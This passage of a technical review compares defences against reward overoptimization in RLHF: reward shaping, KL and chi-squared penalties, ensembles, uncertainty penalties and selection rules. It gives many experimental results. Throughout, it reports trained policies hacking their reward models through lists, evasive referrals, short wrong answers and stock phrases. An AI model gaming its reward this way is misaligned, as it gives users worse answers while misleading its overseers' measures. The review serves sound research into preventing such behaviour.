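The team's alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses β for the second purpose. It draws n responses, computes λ from their scores, and then samples new responses, accepting each with probability proportional to max(0, r − λ). Suppose the first four draws score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, and β = 0.2. Then λ is 0.4, and the relative weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3. If new draws have the same four scores equally often, the method returns a response scoring 1.0 three quarters of the time and one scoring 0.6 otherwise. Best-of-n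 with a large n would nearly always return a response scoring 1.0.

For a fixed β, drawing more responses only makes the method follow its ideal policy more closely, so its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. On GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while the new method's accuracy didn't fall in that way. The new method's average score also stopped rising beyond a certain n, as the theory predicts.

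Neither chi-squared method detects which scores are wrong. Both rely on the reward model being accurate on average over π0's responses, so they offer little protection against an error that is common among those responses, such as overrating every list. The method of Yu and colleagues does distinguish between responses with equally high scores, by subtracting more from those with unusual features.

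### Policies that act over many steps

For an agent that acts over many steps, a penalty can compare either the actions it chooses or the states it visits. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), cited by Kwa and colleagues, showed in *Preventing reward hacking with occupancy measure regularization* that a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective, and proposed comparing state visits instead. Suppose that early in a run of 1,000 steps, an agent can open a door to a room it never leaves. The reference policy opens the door 1% of the time, and the new policy always does. If the two policies otherwise behave identically, the KL divergence between their actions averages only 0.005 nats per step, although the new policy spends nearly all its time in a room the reference policy rarely enters.

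Comparing state visits reveals this change, but Kwa and colleagues point out that KL divergence between state visits has the same weakness under heavy-tailed errors. A chi-squared penalty on state visits would address both problems, at least when the learned and true rewards are correlated over the states that the reference policy visits. Liu, Sun and Zheng's worst-case formula then bounds the possible loss using that correlation and the chi-squared divergence.

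## What ablations show about why concave shaping helps

An ablation removes one part of a method and measures what changes. Ablations are useful here because the competing explanations differ on which part of the curve helps and under what conditions shaping should help.

If shaping mainly guards against reward error, it should help most under strong optimization, when the policy has moved far enough from π0 to find responses that the reward model overrates. Those responses have high scores, so most of the benefit should come from the flat top of the curve. The benefit should appear even with a single dimension and should vanish when the scores are accurate.

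If shaping mainly expresses a preference for balance, it should help whenever training combines several dimensions, even when optimization is weak and the scores are accurate. The flat top would then have no special importance. A point only needs to count for more below the threshold than above it, and making the curve steeper at the bottom achieves this just as well.

The predictions overlap somewhat. Random scoring errors can mislead best-of-n, which involves no training, and optimizing a raw sum harder can produce more lopsided responses even if every score is right. So we can't tell from the strength of optimization alone why concave shaping helps.

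### The log-sigmoid with one reward

Wang and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid on Anthropic's public comparisons of chatbot replies, about 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. For each quality, they trained a T5 reward model with 220 million parameters on half of the data. They used the other half to train the policy, a small Google model called PaLM-2-XXS, with PPO. They repeated the training with many values of β to compare shaped and raw rewards at the same KL divergence. For helpfulness, β ranged from about 0.02 to 0.14 with the shaped reward and from about 0.09 to 0.29 with the raw one.

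Two judges compared the results with the starting model. One was T5-XXL, a much larger reward model. A response counted as a win if T5-XXL scored it above the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses for helpfulness, or above the 95th for harmlessness. The other judge was a medium-sized PaLM-2 model, which was shown a response from each policy and picked one, eight times in each order. With one dimension at a time, the shaped reward won more often under both judges at every KL divergence. The PaLM-2 result is more convincing because T5-XXL was trained on the same comparisons as the small reward models and may share their mistakes.

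With only one reward, shaping cannot help by balancing rewards, so this improvement must have another source. At matched KL divergence, the shaped policy had fewer very high and very low scores. Wang and colleagues interpret the reduction in very high scores as less reward hacking.

The missing low scores could have a cause unrelated to reward error. Suppose the scores for a prompt are normally distributed under π0 and β = 1. Training on the raw reward moves the policy by 0.5 nats on a prompt whose scores have a standard deviation of 1, and by 8 nats if the standard deviation is 4. With the log-sigmoid and a reference at each prompt's 85th percentile, the policy never moves more than about 1.9 nats on a prompt, however widely its scores vary. At the same average KL divergence, shaping therefore moves the policy more on prompts where the raw reward would move it little, which would be an advantage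 even if the reward model were perfect.

The evidence about shortcuts points more clearly to reward error. Wang and colleagues counted how often policies trained for helpfulness wrote lists. Eisenstein and colleagues had found that reward model ensembles couldn't prevent this habit. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues examined a policy trained on the raw reward to a KL divergence of about 14 nats. It gave similar replies to quite different questions, mainly telling the user to talk to a professional. They then counted replies containing words such as "therapist", "doctor" and "lawyer". Policies trained on the raw reward exploited both shortcuts, and shaping reduced both substantially.

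Wang and colleagues also sorted responses by the small reward model's score and checked them with T5-XXL. Shaping reduced the gap between the two models most clearly among the highest-scoring responses, as one would expect if the flat top protects against reward model error. The log-sigmoid's limit on the density ratio probably isn't the reason, because with β = 0.02 and standard normal scores, training could still make a response about 50,000 times as likely as before.

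### Centring the scores

The log-sigmoid method subtracts a reference score for each prompt and then applies the curve. Wang and colleagues tested each step alone on the helpfulness task. Subtracting the reference left performance unchanged, as expected, since it only moves each prompt's zero point. Applying the curve without subtracting the reference performed worse than using the raw reward.

Because the zero point of Bradley-Terry scores is arbitrary, that second result is weak evidence for or against either explanation, even though it may look like evidence against the flat top. The bend needs to come at a sensible level of quality whether the designer wants to guard against errors or wants balance.

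*SHIFT* (2026), which presents a method for training video models, reports a similar problem. Its reward models output an unbounded score for how real a video looks. Passing the scores through σ pushed most of them close to 0 or 1, which left almost no differences between samples, and training stalled. Subtracting the group's average from the raw scores and then clipping the result also bounds the reward signal, and it worked better.

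### Two rewards at once

Wang and colleagues combined helpfulness and harmlessness in two ways, by summing the shaped rewards and by taking a weighted sum of the raw ones. The shaped sum did better in best-of-n, with n up to 191, and in reinforcement learning at low KL divergence. Its lead grew much larger at high KL divergence. A poor choice of weights can't explain the difference, because they tried nine weightings of the raw rewards and reported the best.

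They think both explanations are right. A policy close to its starting point has little opportunity for reward hacking, so they attribute the early lead mainly to the AND effect and the later growth to reduced hacking. Consistent with this, a response's two scores tended to be similar under the shaped sum, while under the raw sum one was often much higher than the other.

Combining raw rewards also made hacking worse than with one reward. The policy pushed its harmlessness score very high, even though harmlessness had the smaller weight, and then exploited the helpfulness reward model more to keep its helpfulness score high. An unbalanced objective can therefore cause overoptimization, which makes the two explanations harder to separate than the predictions suggest.

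Reward errors can affect results even at low KL divergence. Best-of-n, for example, favours responses that the reward model overrates. In a raw sum, one large error on one dimension can decide which response is chosen, while the log-sigmoid shrinks that error. Some of the early lead may therefore come from protection against noise.

The measure of success also favoured balance. A response counted as a win only if T5-XXL scored it above the starting model's median on *both* dimensions. A response 0.1 points above both medians would win, while one 5 points above the first and 0.1 below the second would lose. The experiment shows that optimising the shaped sum achieves this goal better than optimising a raw sum, but not whether people want balanced responses. Judges could test that by choosing between balanced and lopsided responses without a rule about medians.

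### The two halves of the Inada curve

Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed each half of their curve separately, which comes closer to a direct test of the predictions. The policy and both reward models started from Gemma 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. They used a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to compare each trained policy with one trained on the raw sum. The main experiment shaped only the harmlessness score.

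The first three rows of the table show the full method and its two ablations, and the rest come from the team's search over settings. Win rates exclude ties.

| Shaped score | Threshold | Slope below | Above the threshold | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0 | 2 | logarithm | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Harmlessness | 0 | 1 | logarithm | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Harmlessness | 0 | 2 | straight line | 0.65 | 0.60 |
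| Harmlessness | −1 | 1 | logarithm | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Harmlessness | 5 | 1 | logarithm | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Harmlessness | 5 | 2 | logarithm | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Harmlessness | 0 | 3 | straight line | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | −3 | 1 | straight line | 0.75 | 0.52 |

Replacing the logarithm with a straight line of slope 1 made little difference overall. Harmlessness fell and helpfulness rose, and the average over the two dimensions was slightly higher without the logarithm (0.58 against 0.565, counting ties as half a win). The resulting curve is still concave because its slope drops from 2 to 1 at the threshold, but it doesn't flatten further above that. Taken at face value, this counts against the idea that concave shaping helps because the curve flattens at the top, and it fits the balance explanation.

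Removing the steeper slope below the threshold had a much larger effect. Helpfulness fell to 0.07, and the team read the responses and found that the policy was avoiding questions instead of answering them. This version's harmlessness win rate of 0.88 is misleading because 82% of those comparisons were ties. With ties included, it did slightly worse than the full method.

Neither explanation predicts this collapse. This version never rewards an extra point of harmlessness more than the raw sum does, and it leaves the reward for helpfulness unchanged, so the policy should have become more helpful, if anything. Evasive answers are an easy way to inflate a harmlessness score, so a curve that guards against exploitation should have made them rarer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that the steeper slope matters because it heavily penalizes very harmful responses, but that would be a reason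 to expect more evasion with the slope than without it.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues' results with other settings suggest that much of this is chance. The collapse disappears when the threshold is moved to −1 or 5, but a similar collapse appears with the steeper slope and a threshold of 5. Tripling the penalty for harmful responses produced a policy that lost three quarters of its decided harmlessness comparisons.

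The most damaging result is in the last row of the table, where a straight line with slope 1 on both sides of a threshold of −3 just adds 3 points to every helpfulness score. This can't change the optimal policy, although it may briefly disturb training while the value network learns the new average. Yet this run matched the full method on both win rates. Across the five runs that only shifted one of the scores, harmlessness win rates ranged from 0.47 to 0.75 and helpfulness win rates from 0.51 to 0.67.

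The reported standard errors, about 0.01, are what we would expect from sampling 2,000 test prompts alone, so they don't include variation between training runs. The team also chose the full method's settings because they did best on validation prompts. If those settings did best partly because of a lucky training run, testing on new prompts wouldn't correct for that, since it tests the same trained model. Establishing that the curve helps would require training each version several times with different random seeds.

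The paper's examples give the error explanation some support. The policy trained on the raw sum told a user who asked about hot dog toppings that it was not a doctor, and it ended many answers with "I hope this helps!" and a smiley face. The full method's answers to the same prompts were mostly relevant. But these are a few examples from a small model, and without repeated runs it's unclear whether concave shaping caused the difference.

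### Stopping each reward at its turning point

A designer who wants only to guard against error could find the score at which each reward stops tracking quality and train up to that point. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tried this by training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's line matched the wording of the real line, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. For the true reward, they averaged several other measures of wording and variety, and they chose those measures so that overoptimization would occur with both rewards.

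One study first trained policies on each reward alone. Quality rose and then fell, giving a turning point for each reward. The study then fitted a surface that predicted quality from both scores together. The surface peaked at a different pair of scores from the two separate turning points, and aiming for that peak produced better results. How far training can safely push one reward therefore depends on the level of the other.

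This is a problem for methods that shape each reward separately and add the results, because the point where one reward's curve flattens can't depend on the other reward's score. Wang and colleagues lowered their reference values when they combined two rewards, but they chose them by hand and expected that better ones existed.

Moskovitz and colleagues compared several ways to use the turning points. Their best method stayed as close as possible to π0 while holding each average score at its target. It adjusted the weight on each reward during training, and a weight could become negative if its score overshot the target. A second method, which required the scores only to reach their targets, did nearly as well. A third maximized the weighted sum with a cap on each score, roughly as a saturating reward does. It did worse than both, probably because its weights and scores swung back and forth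 during training.

Lowering both targets by 10% made quality improve faster at first but level off too early, while raising them by 10% led the policy to overoptimize. The best method also held up better than ordinary PPO when training ran three times as long as planned. This fits the prediction that limiting high scores helps most under strong optimization. However, the team designed its quality measure to have turning points, beyond which higher scores mean lower quality. The experiment therefore shows what a designer can gain by knowing where those points are, but it doesn't show how often real rewards have them.

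Finding turning points also requires access to the true reward. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the training needed by using a search that adjusts the targets during a single run, though it sometimes settled on a suboptimal pair of targets. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* adapted the method to a single learned reward model by training several policies against it and using the most conservative turning point.

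### Accurate scores and weak optimization

The balance explanation predicts a benefit even when the scores are accurate. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a useful test because its mathematics rewards came from explicit rules. Yuan, Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on an equal sum of rewards for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. In one stretch of five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because the policy had learned to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers.

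The team's remedy gives more weight to rewards that lag behind the others, fluctuate or stop improving. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% after training with changing weights. Format compliance was lower with changing weights, at 70.2%, than with fixed weights, at 94.4%.

So a fixed sum can fail without any reward error, but this is not quite evidence for concave shaping. Applying a curve to a pass-or-fail score only changes the gap between passing and failing, which is the same as changing the score's weight. To favour whichever reward lags, the curve would have to apply to each reward's *average* over many responses. The failure also doesn't show that a sum misstates what people want, because a response that is correct, well formatted and short still gets the highest total under the fixed sum. The policy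 learned to earn the two easy rewards first and then produced too few correct answers to learn from.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a reward before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how a weighted sum of criteria changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Counting the same criteria only in groups removed the gain from naming an item but did not make the key advice count for more, since deleting it still lowered the reward by only 0.8. Cutting the trained model's answers by 42% left their appropriateness unchanged, so length was not the main problem.

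The best curve can also depend on how people will use the model. *InfAlign* (2024) considers systems that draw several responses and keep one. A steeply *convex* exponential curve worked well for a system that returns the best of four responses. When performance was judged by the worst of several responses, a logarithm did better than no transformation. A developer might therefore want a concave reward because one bad response can do a lot of damage, even if the reward model is accurate and the reward has only one dimension.

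The error explanation also predicts benefits under weak optimization. Fan and colleagues ranked existing responses by how many criteria they satisfied, without training a policy. The correct ranking in this test depends only on that count, so it doesn't favor balanced responses. But satisfying a criterion raises the judge's score more for some criteria than for others, with a standard deviation of about 9 points. A response that satisfies two criteria worth 13 points each can therefore rank below one that satisfies a single criterion worth 31.

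With the raw scores, the judge ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when these differences favoured the better response and 86.4% when they favoured the worse one. Among the methods Fan and colleagues compared, clipping each criterion's score gave the most accurate rankings. Counting the judge's yes-or-no verdicts was far less accurate than using the raw scores, largely because it produced many ties.

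Clipping at both ends is closer to the S-shaped curve that suits heavy-tailed errors than to a concave one. Still, the result weakens the inference Wang and colleagues drew from their results at low KL divergence. Limiting large scores improved the rankings here without any optimization or preference for balance, so an early advantage for shaping can come from errors in the scores alone.

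## Direct comparisons of shaping, ensembles and KL penalties

A developer choosing between reward shaping, an ensemble and a stronger KL penalty needs to compare them using the same data, policy and judge. Few studies do this. Fu and colleagues compare an unusually wide range of methods in one set-up, but their headline results are weaker evidence about concavity than they first appear to be.

### A sigmoid reward and its rivals

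Their own method, Preference As Reward (PAR), rewards a response with the reward model's estimate of its chance of beating a reference response from the starting model:

u = (1/M) Σₘ σ(r − r_ref,m)

The team used ten reference responses per prompt (M = 10), but one worked about as well. If p is the chance that a response beats a single reference, PAR's reward is p and the log-sigmoid's is log p. PAR's slope with respect to the reward model's score is p(1 − p), so it is steepest when the response ties with the reference and flattens in both directions. This makes PAR concave only above the reference. Heavy-tailed errors would justify its flat lower end, which the log-sigmoid lacks.

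The team trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with PPO on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of compared responses. The reward model agreed with the dataset's preferences on about 70% of test pairs. After one pass through the prompts, DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. The win rates below are adjusted for length because judges tend to favour long answers, and 50% means a policy did as well as the starting model. MT-Bench tests conversations and is scored out of 10.

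| Reward | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Standardized score | 0.0% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Score clipped near its running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Weight-averaged reward models | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Min-max rescaling | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

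Two other changes to the reward model, one of which separated length from quality, also scored zero.

A win rate near zero means that the policy had stopped writing sensible answers. When a user asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, the policy trained on raw scores strung together technical and space-related words, including a phrase about "sculpting celestial gardens". The table therefore mostly shows which methods keep the policy sensible through a full pass of training with a weak KL penalty, rather than which can produce the best model. Fu and colleagues say that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint's win rate, and that its main advantage is that it keeps the policy good for longer. A developer who could measure the true reward often and stop in time would gain much less from PAR.

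The order of the middle entries also depends on the measure. The log-sigmoid's win rate is below 50% with the length adjustment but 53.8% without it, and the log-sigmoid beats the weight-averaged reward models on MT-Bench. The four-point gap between PAR and min-max rescaling could be chance, since the team does not report how much results vary between training runs.

### Shrinking the reward strengthens the KL penalty

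Min-max rescaling subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range, which puts every reward between 0 and 1. At any given moment this transformation is linear, so it has no diminishing returns. Its result is hard to reconcile with the idea that concavity explains most of the benefit of reward shaping.

The scale of the rewards may explain this. The default KL weight was β = 0.005, and dividing the reward by 20 changes the optimal policy exactly as multiplying β by 20 would. If the scores ranged over 20 points, min-max rescaling would be equivalent to using raw scores with β = 0.1. In a separate test with raw scores, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score and improved the win rate. But the benchmark table has no entry for raw scores with a well-tuned β, so it can't show whether PAR beats a well-tuned KL penalty.

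The failure of standardization supports the same conclusion. Standardization is also linear, but it divides by the standard deviation instead of the range. If 33,000 scores are normally distributed, their range is about eight standard deviations, so standardized rewards are about eight times as large as min-max ones. Standardized rewards scored zero, compared with 67% for min-max rewards. The team's PPO code rescales advantages within each batch, which removes the overall size of the reward from the policy update. Size can still affect training through the balance between reward and KL penalty, or through the critic.

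PAR shrinks the reward too, by an amount that depends on the score. When two responses have similar scores, how strongly training favors one over the other depends on the slope of the curve divided by β. Dividing β by the slope therefore gives the KL weight that would have the same local effect if raw scores were used. The table lists this weight for β = 0.005 and a single reference.

| Chance of beating the reference | Raw score | Min-max, 20-point range | Log-sigmoid | PAR |
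|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 99% | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Above the reference, PAR's curve and the log-sigmoid both act like a KL penalty that gets stronger as the score rises. They are almost identical near the top, so PAR's lead probably comes from other differences. The log-sigmoid keeps its full slope at very low scores, so false low scores can disturb training more. It also used a higher reference, the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, so its curve flattens at a higher score. The KL weight may also have hurt the log-sigmoid, since Wang and colleagues never went below about 0.02 when they used it to train for helpfulness.

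Some evidence suggests that the shape of the curve also matters. When training continued for a second pass, the win rates of min-max rescaling and the weight-averaged reward models declined, while PAR's stayed high. We would expect this if a penalty of fixed strength eventually becomes too weak for the scores the policy can reach.

The team also tried a steeper sigmoid with the same limits as PAR, 0 and 1, but centred three points above the reference, where the reward model gives the response a 95% chance of beating the reference. The policy learned slowly at first and overoptimized later, so limiting the reward isn't enough if the curve is steepest in the wrong place.

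The reward model's calibration may explain why that place was wrong. Its estimated chance of winning tracked DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 80% but predicted them poorly above that. This is the study's most direct support for treating shaping as a guard against reward error. However, policies with high average scores have usually also moved far from the starting model, so either the high scores or the distance could be responsible for the errors.

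Clipping scored zero even though it bounds the reward on both sides. Its limits were one standard deviation either side of the running mean, so the ceiling rose with the policy's scores, which may explain the apparent contradiction with the other results. When the team tested fixed ceilings on the raw score, lower ceilings improved the win rate.

### How much of the gain comes from a steadier critic?

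Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to the critic, the network that predicts future reward in PPO. The critic's loss was steadier with PAR than with raw scores. The paper's variance bound is too loose to explain this, but the limited range of the reward may explain it. The reward model's score is added only at the end of a response, and PAR keeps it between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 0.25. Min-max rescaling has the same limit, so its success is consistent with this explanation.

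To test the idea, the team compared PAR with raw scores on Anthropic's helpfulness data, using four base models and three reinforcement learning algorithms. These were PPO, A2C (a simpler method without PPO's limits on each update) and GRPO, which, unlike the other two, has no critic. The team also ran DPO for comparison. GPT-5-nano judged the answers this time. Two authors checked 200 of its verdicts and agreed with about 75% of them, close to the 78% on which they agreed with each other.

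The runs with a critic failed in two ways. With A2C and Gemma 2 2B, training on raw scores first raised the reward model's score from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate fell, which is ordinary overoptimization. Then the reward model's score dropped to 1.7, and the win rate ended at 40%, compared with about 74% for PAR. A policy that is exploiting a reward model doesn't lose reward, so the later drop must be a breakdown in training. PPO with raw scores broke down similarly on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and PAR prevented the breakdown on both models.

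Even without shaping, GRPO was much steadier, and PAR made less difference. On Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate with raw scores fell from 68% to 52% while the reward model's score kept rising. PAR ended near 62%, and DPO beat both with 74%. On Qwen3-4B-Base, which showed no lasting overoptimization, raw scores finished slightly ahead of PAR, 84% to 81%.

PAR's smaller effect under GRPO supports the critic explanation, but PAR should also help less under GRPO if it works through the KL penalty or saturation. GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which undoes most of the curve's flattening. The KL term is outside this division, so shrinking the rewards doesn't make the penalty relatively stronger.

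A cleaner test would keep PPO and divide both the raw reward and β by the same large number. This leaves the optimal policy and the balance between reward and penalty unchanged, but gives the critic smaller targets. If the breakdowns disappeared, the size of the critic's targets would be the cause.

A steadier critic can't completely prevent overoptimization, because overoptimization also occurs in training without a critic. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with a variant of GRPO that skips the division. They used one reward model for clinical counselling and another for creative writing. Both reward models' scores kept rising, but the score on an outside counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the score on a writing benchmark fell from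 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic".

Their remedy, Dynalize, has a large language model read a sample of responses every five training steps and describe each habit that the reward model seems to encourage. A smaller model then checks every response and subtracts half a point for each habit it finds. The final scores rose to 3.80 and 60.5. Unlike a curve, this method can penalize one high-scoring response and not another, although it depends on the models recognizing bad habits. The team did not test shaping, so the study doesn't show how much of the decline a curve would have prevented.

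### Ensembles and other measures of uncertainty

The weight-averaged reward models in Fu and colleagues' comparison come from WARM, a method Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024. The developer trains several reward models and averages their weights, parameter by parameter, into one network. Fu and colleagues averaged five, each trained with its own learning rate and random seed. Scoring a response with the averaged network takes no more compute than with a single reward model.

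WARM's single averaged network gives only one score, so there is no disagreement between members from which to calculate an uncertainty penalty. Averaging smooths out the members' individual errors, but it isn't pessimistic. It also works only for networks that start from the same pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that such networks tend to share mistakes. Fu and colleagues didn't include an ensemble that takes the minimum or penalizes variance, so their study doesn't compare shaping with pessimism in the strict sense.

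An ensemble can use less compute and still have members that disagree. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes earlier work in which the members share one network and differ only in their final scoring layers or in small sets of added weights called LoRA adapters. Of the two, the LoRA version protected better against reward hacking.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared several pessimistic methods under GRPO without the division. One used the variance rule with an ensemble of three reward models, each smaller than the single reward model to keep the total size similar. Another was Zhang and colleagues' AdvPO.

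*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* introduces a third method, BSPO. It learns which tokens could plausibly come next in the reward model's training data and assigns the lowest possible value to all other tokens. BSPO penalizes these other tokens because the reward model ranked 58.1% of pairs correctly when the responses included them, compared with 75.9% when they didn't.

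Ono and colleagues' own method, SignCert-PO, starts from the sign of a response's advantage, which determines whether training makes the response more or less likely. It moves each advantage toward zero, and possibly past it, by ε times the distance between the response's features and the group's average features. Suppose ε = 0.2 and two responses both have an advantage of 1. If their feature distances are 2 and 6, the advantages become 0.6 and −0.2, so training now makes the second, more unusual response less likely. The method also shrinks or reverses negative advantages. It therefore allows for uncertain low scores being too low as well as uncertain high scores being too high, whereas a lower confidence bound allows only for scores being too high.

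The table shows how often a gold model preferred each policy's answer to a human-written one. The first four columns are for summaries of Reddit posts and the last two for general instructions.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | Qwen2.5 3B, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
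| Raw score | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The ensemble did worse than the raw score on all four summary tests and better on both instruction tests. The small size of its members doesn't fully explain this, because larger ones didn't help with Pythia 1B. BSPO ranged from first place to last. Several of these figures, including four of the six for the ensemble, come from a single training run, so the smaller differences mean little. The team also chose settings for all the methods using the gold model, an advantage that developers often lack.

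The study includes a limited comparison with KL penalties and early stopping. With Pythia 1B and β = 0.001, both raw-score training and SignCert-PO collapsed. With β = 0.005 or 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than raw-score training. At β = 0.01, even stopping the raw-score run at its peak would have given a lower gold score than SignCert-PO had at the end. Pessimism therefore did better here than early stopping could, but it still needed a KL penalty. The team didn't try β above 0.01, and Fu and colleagues' results suggest that a much stronger penalty might have helped raw-score training considerably.

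### Choosing among samples

Comparisons are easier without training, because every method can use the same stored responses and scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n with two gentler rules. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λr), where r is the response's score. The choice is nearly uniform when λ is small and approaches best-of-n as λ grows. Best-of-Poisson is best-of-n with a random n. If scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of that of the ideal KL-penalized policy with the same average score. It can therefore stand in for a KL penalty in these tests.

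In their toy example, x is a response's percentile on the reward model's scale, from 0 to 1, and its true reward is proportional to x¹²(1 − x), scaled so that the maximum is 1. True reward therefore rises up to about the 92nd percentile and then falls steeply. A single random response has an average true reward of 0.19. With best-of-n, the average peaks at 0.68 when n is 12 or 13 and falls to 0.32 at n = 80.

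Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward under best-of-n or best-of-Poisson has at most one turning point as optimization gets stronger, which makes the peak easy to find with a sample of true rewards. They also tested best-of-n, best-of-Poisson and soft best-of-n with small trained reward models on 800 prompts, with 12,600 responses to each. When overoptimization occurred, all three rules reached about the same peak if tuned well. Soft best-of-n with a good λ then stayed near the peak as n grew. Some reward models were so poor that any selection made the answers worse, so a random response was best.

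So the rule mattered less than knowing when to stop, which requires access to the true reward. Shaping could affect soft best-of-n but not best-of-n, because only soft best-of-n uses probabilities that depend on the gaps between scores. The tuning method already includes some shaping, since it converts scores to percentiles. When the scores follow a bell curve, that conversion is an S-shaped curve much like PAR's.

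Yu and colleagues argue that KL-style hedging adds little to best-of-n, whose KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. They also consider chi-squared penalties too cautious, because these treat all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model scores them accurately. Their own method gives each response a separate uncertainty penalty. On one school mathematics problem, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first among 1,000 responses, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On another, the penalty moved a correct answer up from 976th to first.

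But the correct answer was also the only one of the two that followed the required format. The team notes that on easy problems, where most responses contain the right answer, the uncertainty measure helps by filtering out badly formatted ones. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better formatting more than better mathematics.

### What each family offers

The evidence in this table comes from different models, data and judges, so the results in different rows can't be ranked against each other.

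| Family | What it guards against | Where it fails | Cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave or S-shaped rewards | Pursuit of very high scores, unstable critics, and one dimension outweighing another | Can't separate accurate scores from equally high mistaken ones, and needs a sensible reference point | Very low: one or more reference responses per prompt | PAR kept a high win rate through two passes of training in Fu and colleagues' tests |
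| Pessimistic ensembles | Errors on which the members disagree | Errors that the members share | Training and running several reward models | In the 2023 ensemble study, the minimum and variance rules with a small KL penalty prevented overoptimization under PPO |
| Weight-averaged reward models | Errors peculiar to one reward model | Shared errors and prolonged training | Training several reward models but running only one | A 60.7% win rate, against 0.1% for a single reward model, in Fu and colleagues' tests |
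| Uncertainty from a single reward model | Unfamiliar responses and fragile rankings | Familiar-looking responses that the reward model misjudges | Low to moderate, though some methods need the reward model's training data | SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of Ono and colleagues' six tests |
| KL penalties | Large overall departures from the reference policy | Heavy-tailed errors, and errors common in the reference policy's own responses | Low, apart from the search for a good β | A larger β lowered the reward model's score and raised the win rate in Fu and colleagues' tests |
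| Limits on the density ratio | Rare but very harmful responses | Errors common under the reference policy, and rare responses that really are excellent | Extra samples or a changed training objective | Proofs for quantilizers and chi-squared penalties, and Huang and colleagues' tests of sampling with large n |
| Stopping at the turning point | Optimizing past the best point | Reward models that mislead from the start | A sample of true rewards | Well-tuned selection rules avoided the decline in Khalaf and colleagues' tests |
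| New penalties during training | Bad habits that appear as the policy changes | Habits that the judge misses or likes | A language model that checks every response | Dynalize ended with higher outside scores on both of Baldo and colleagues' tasks |
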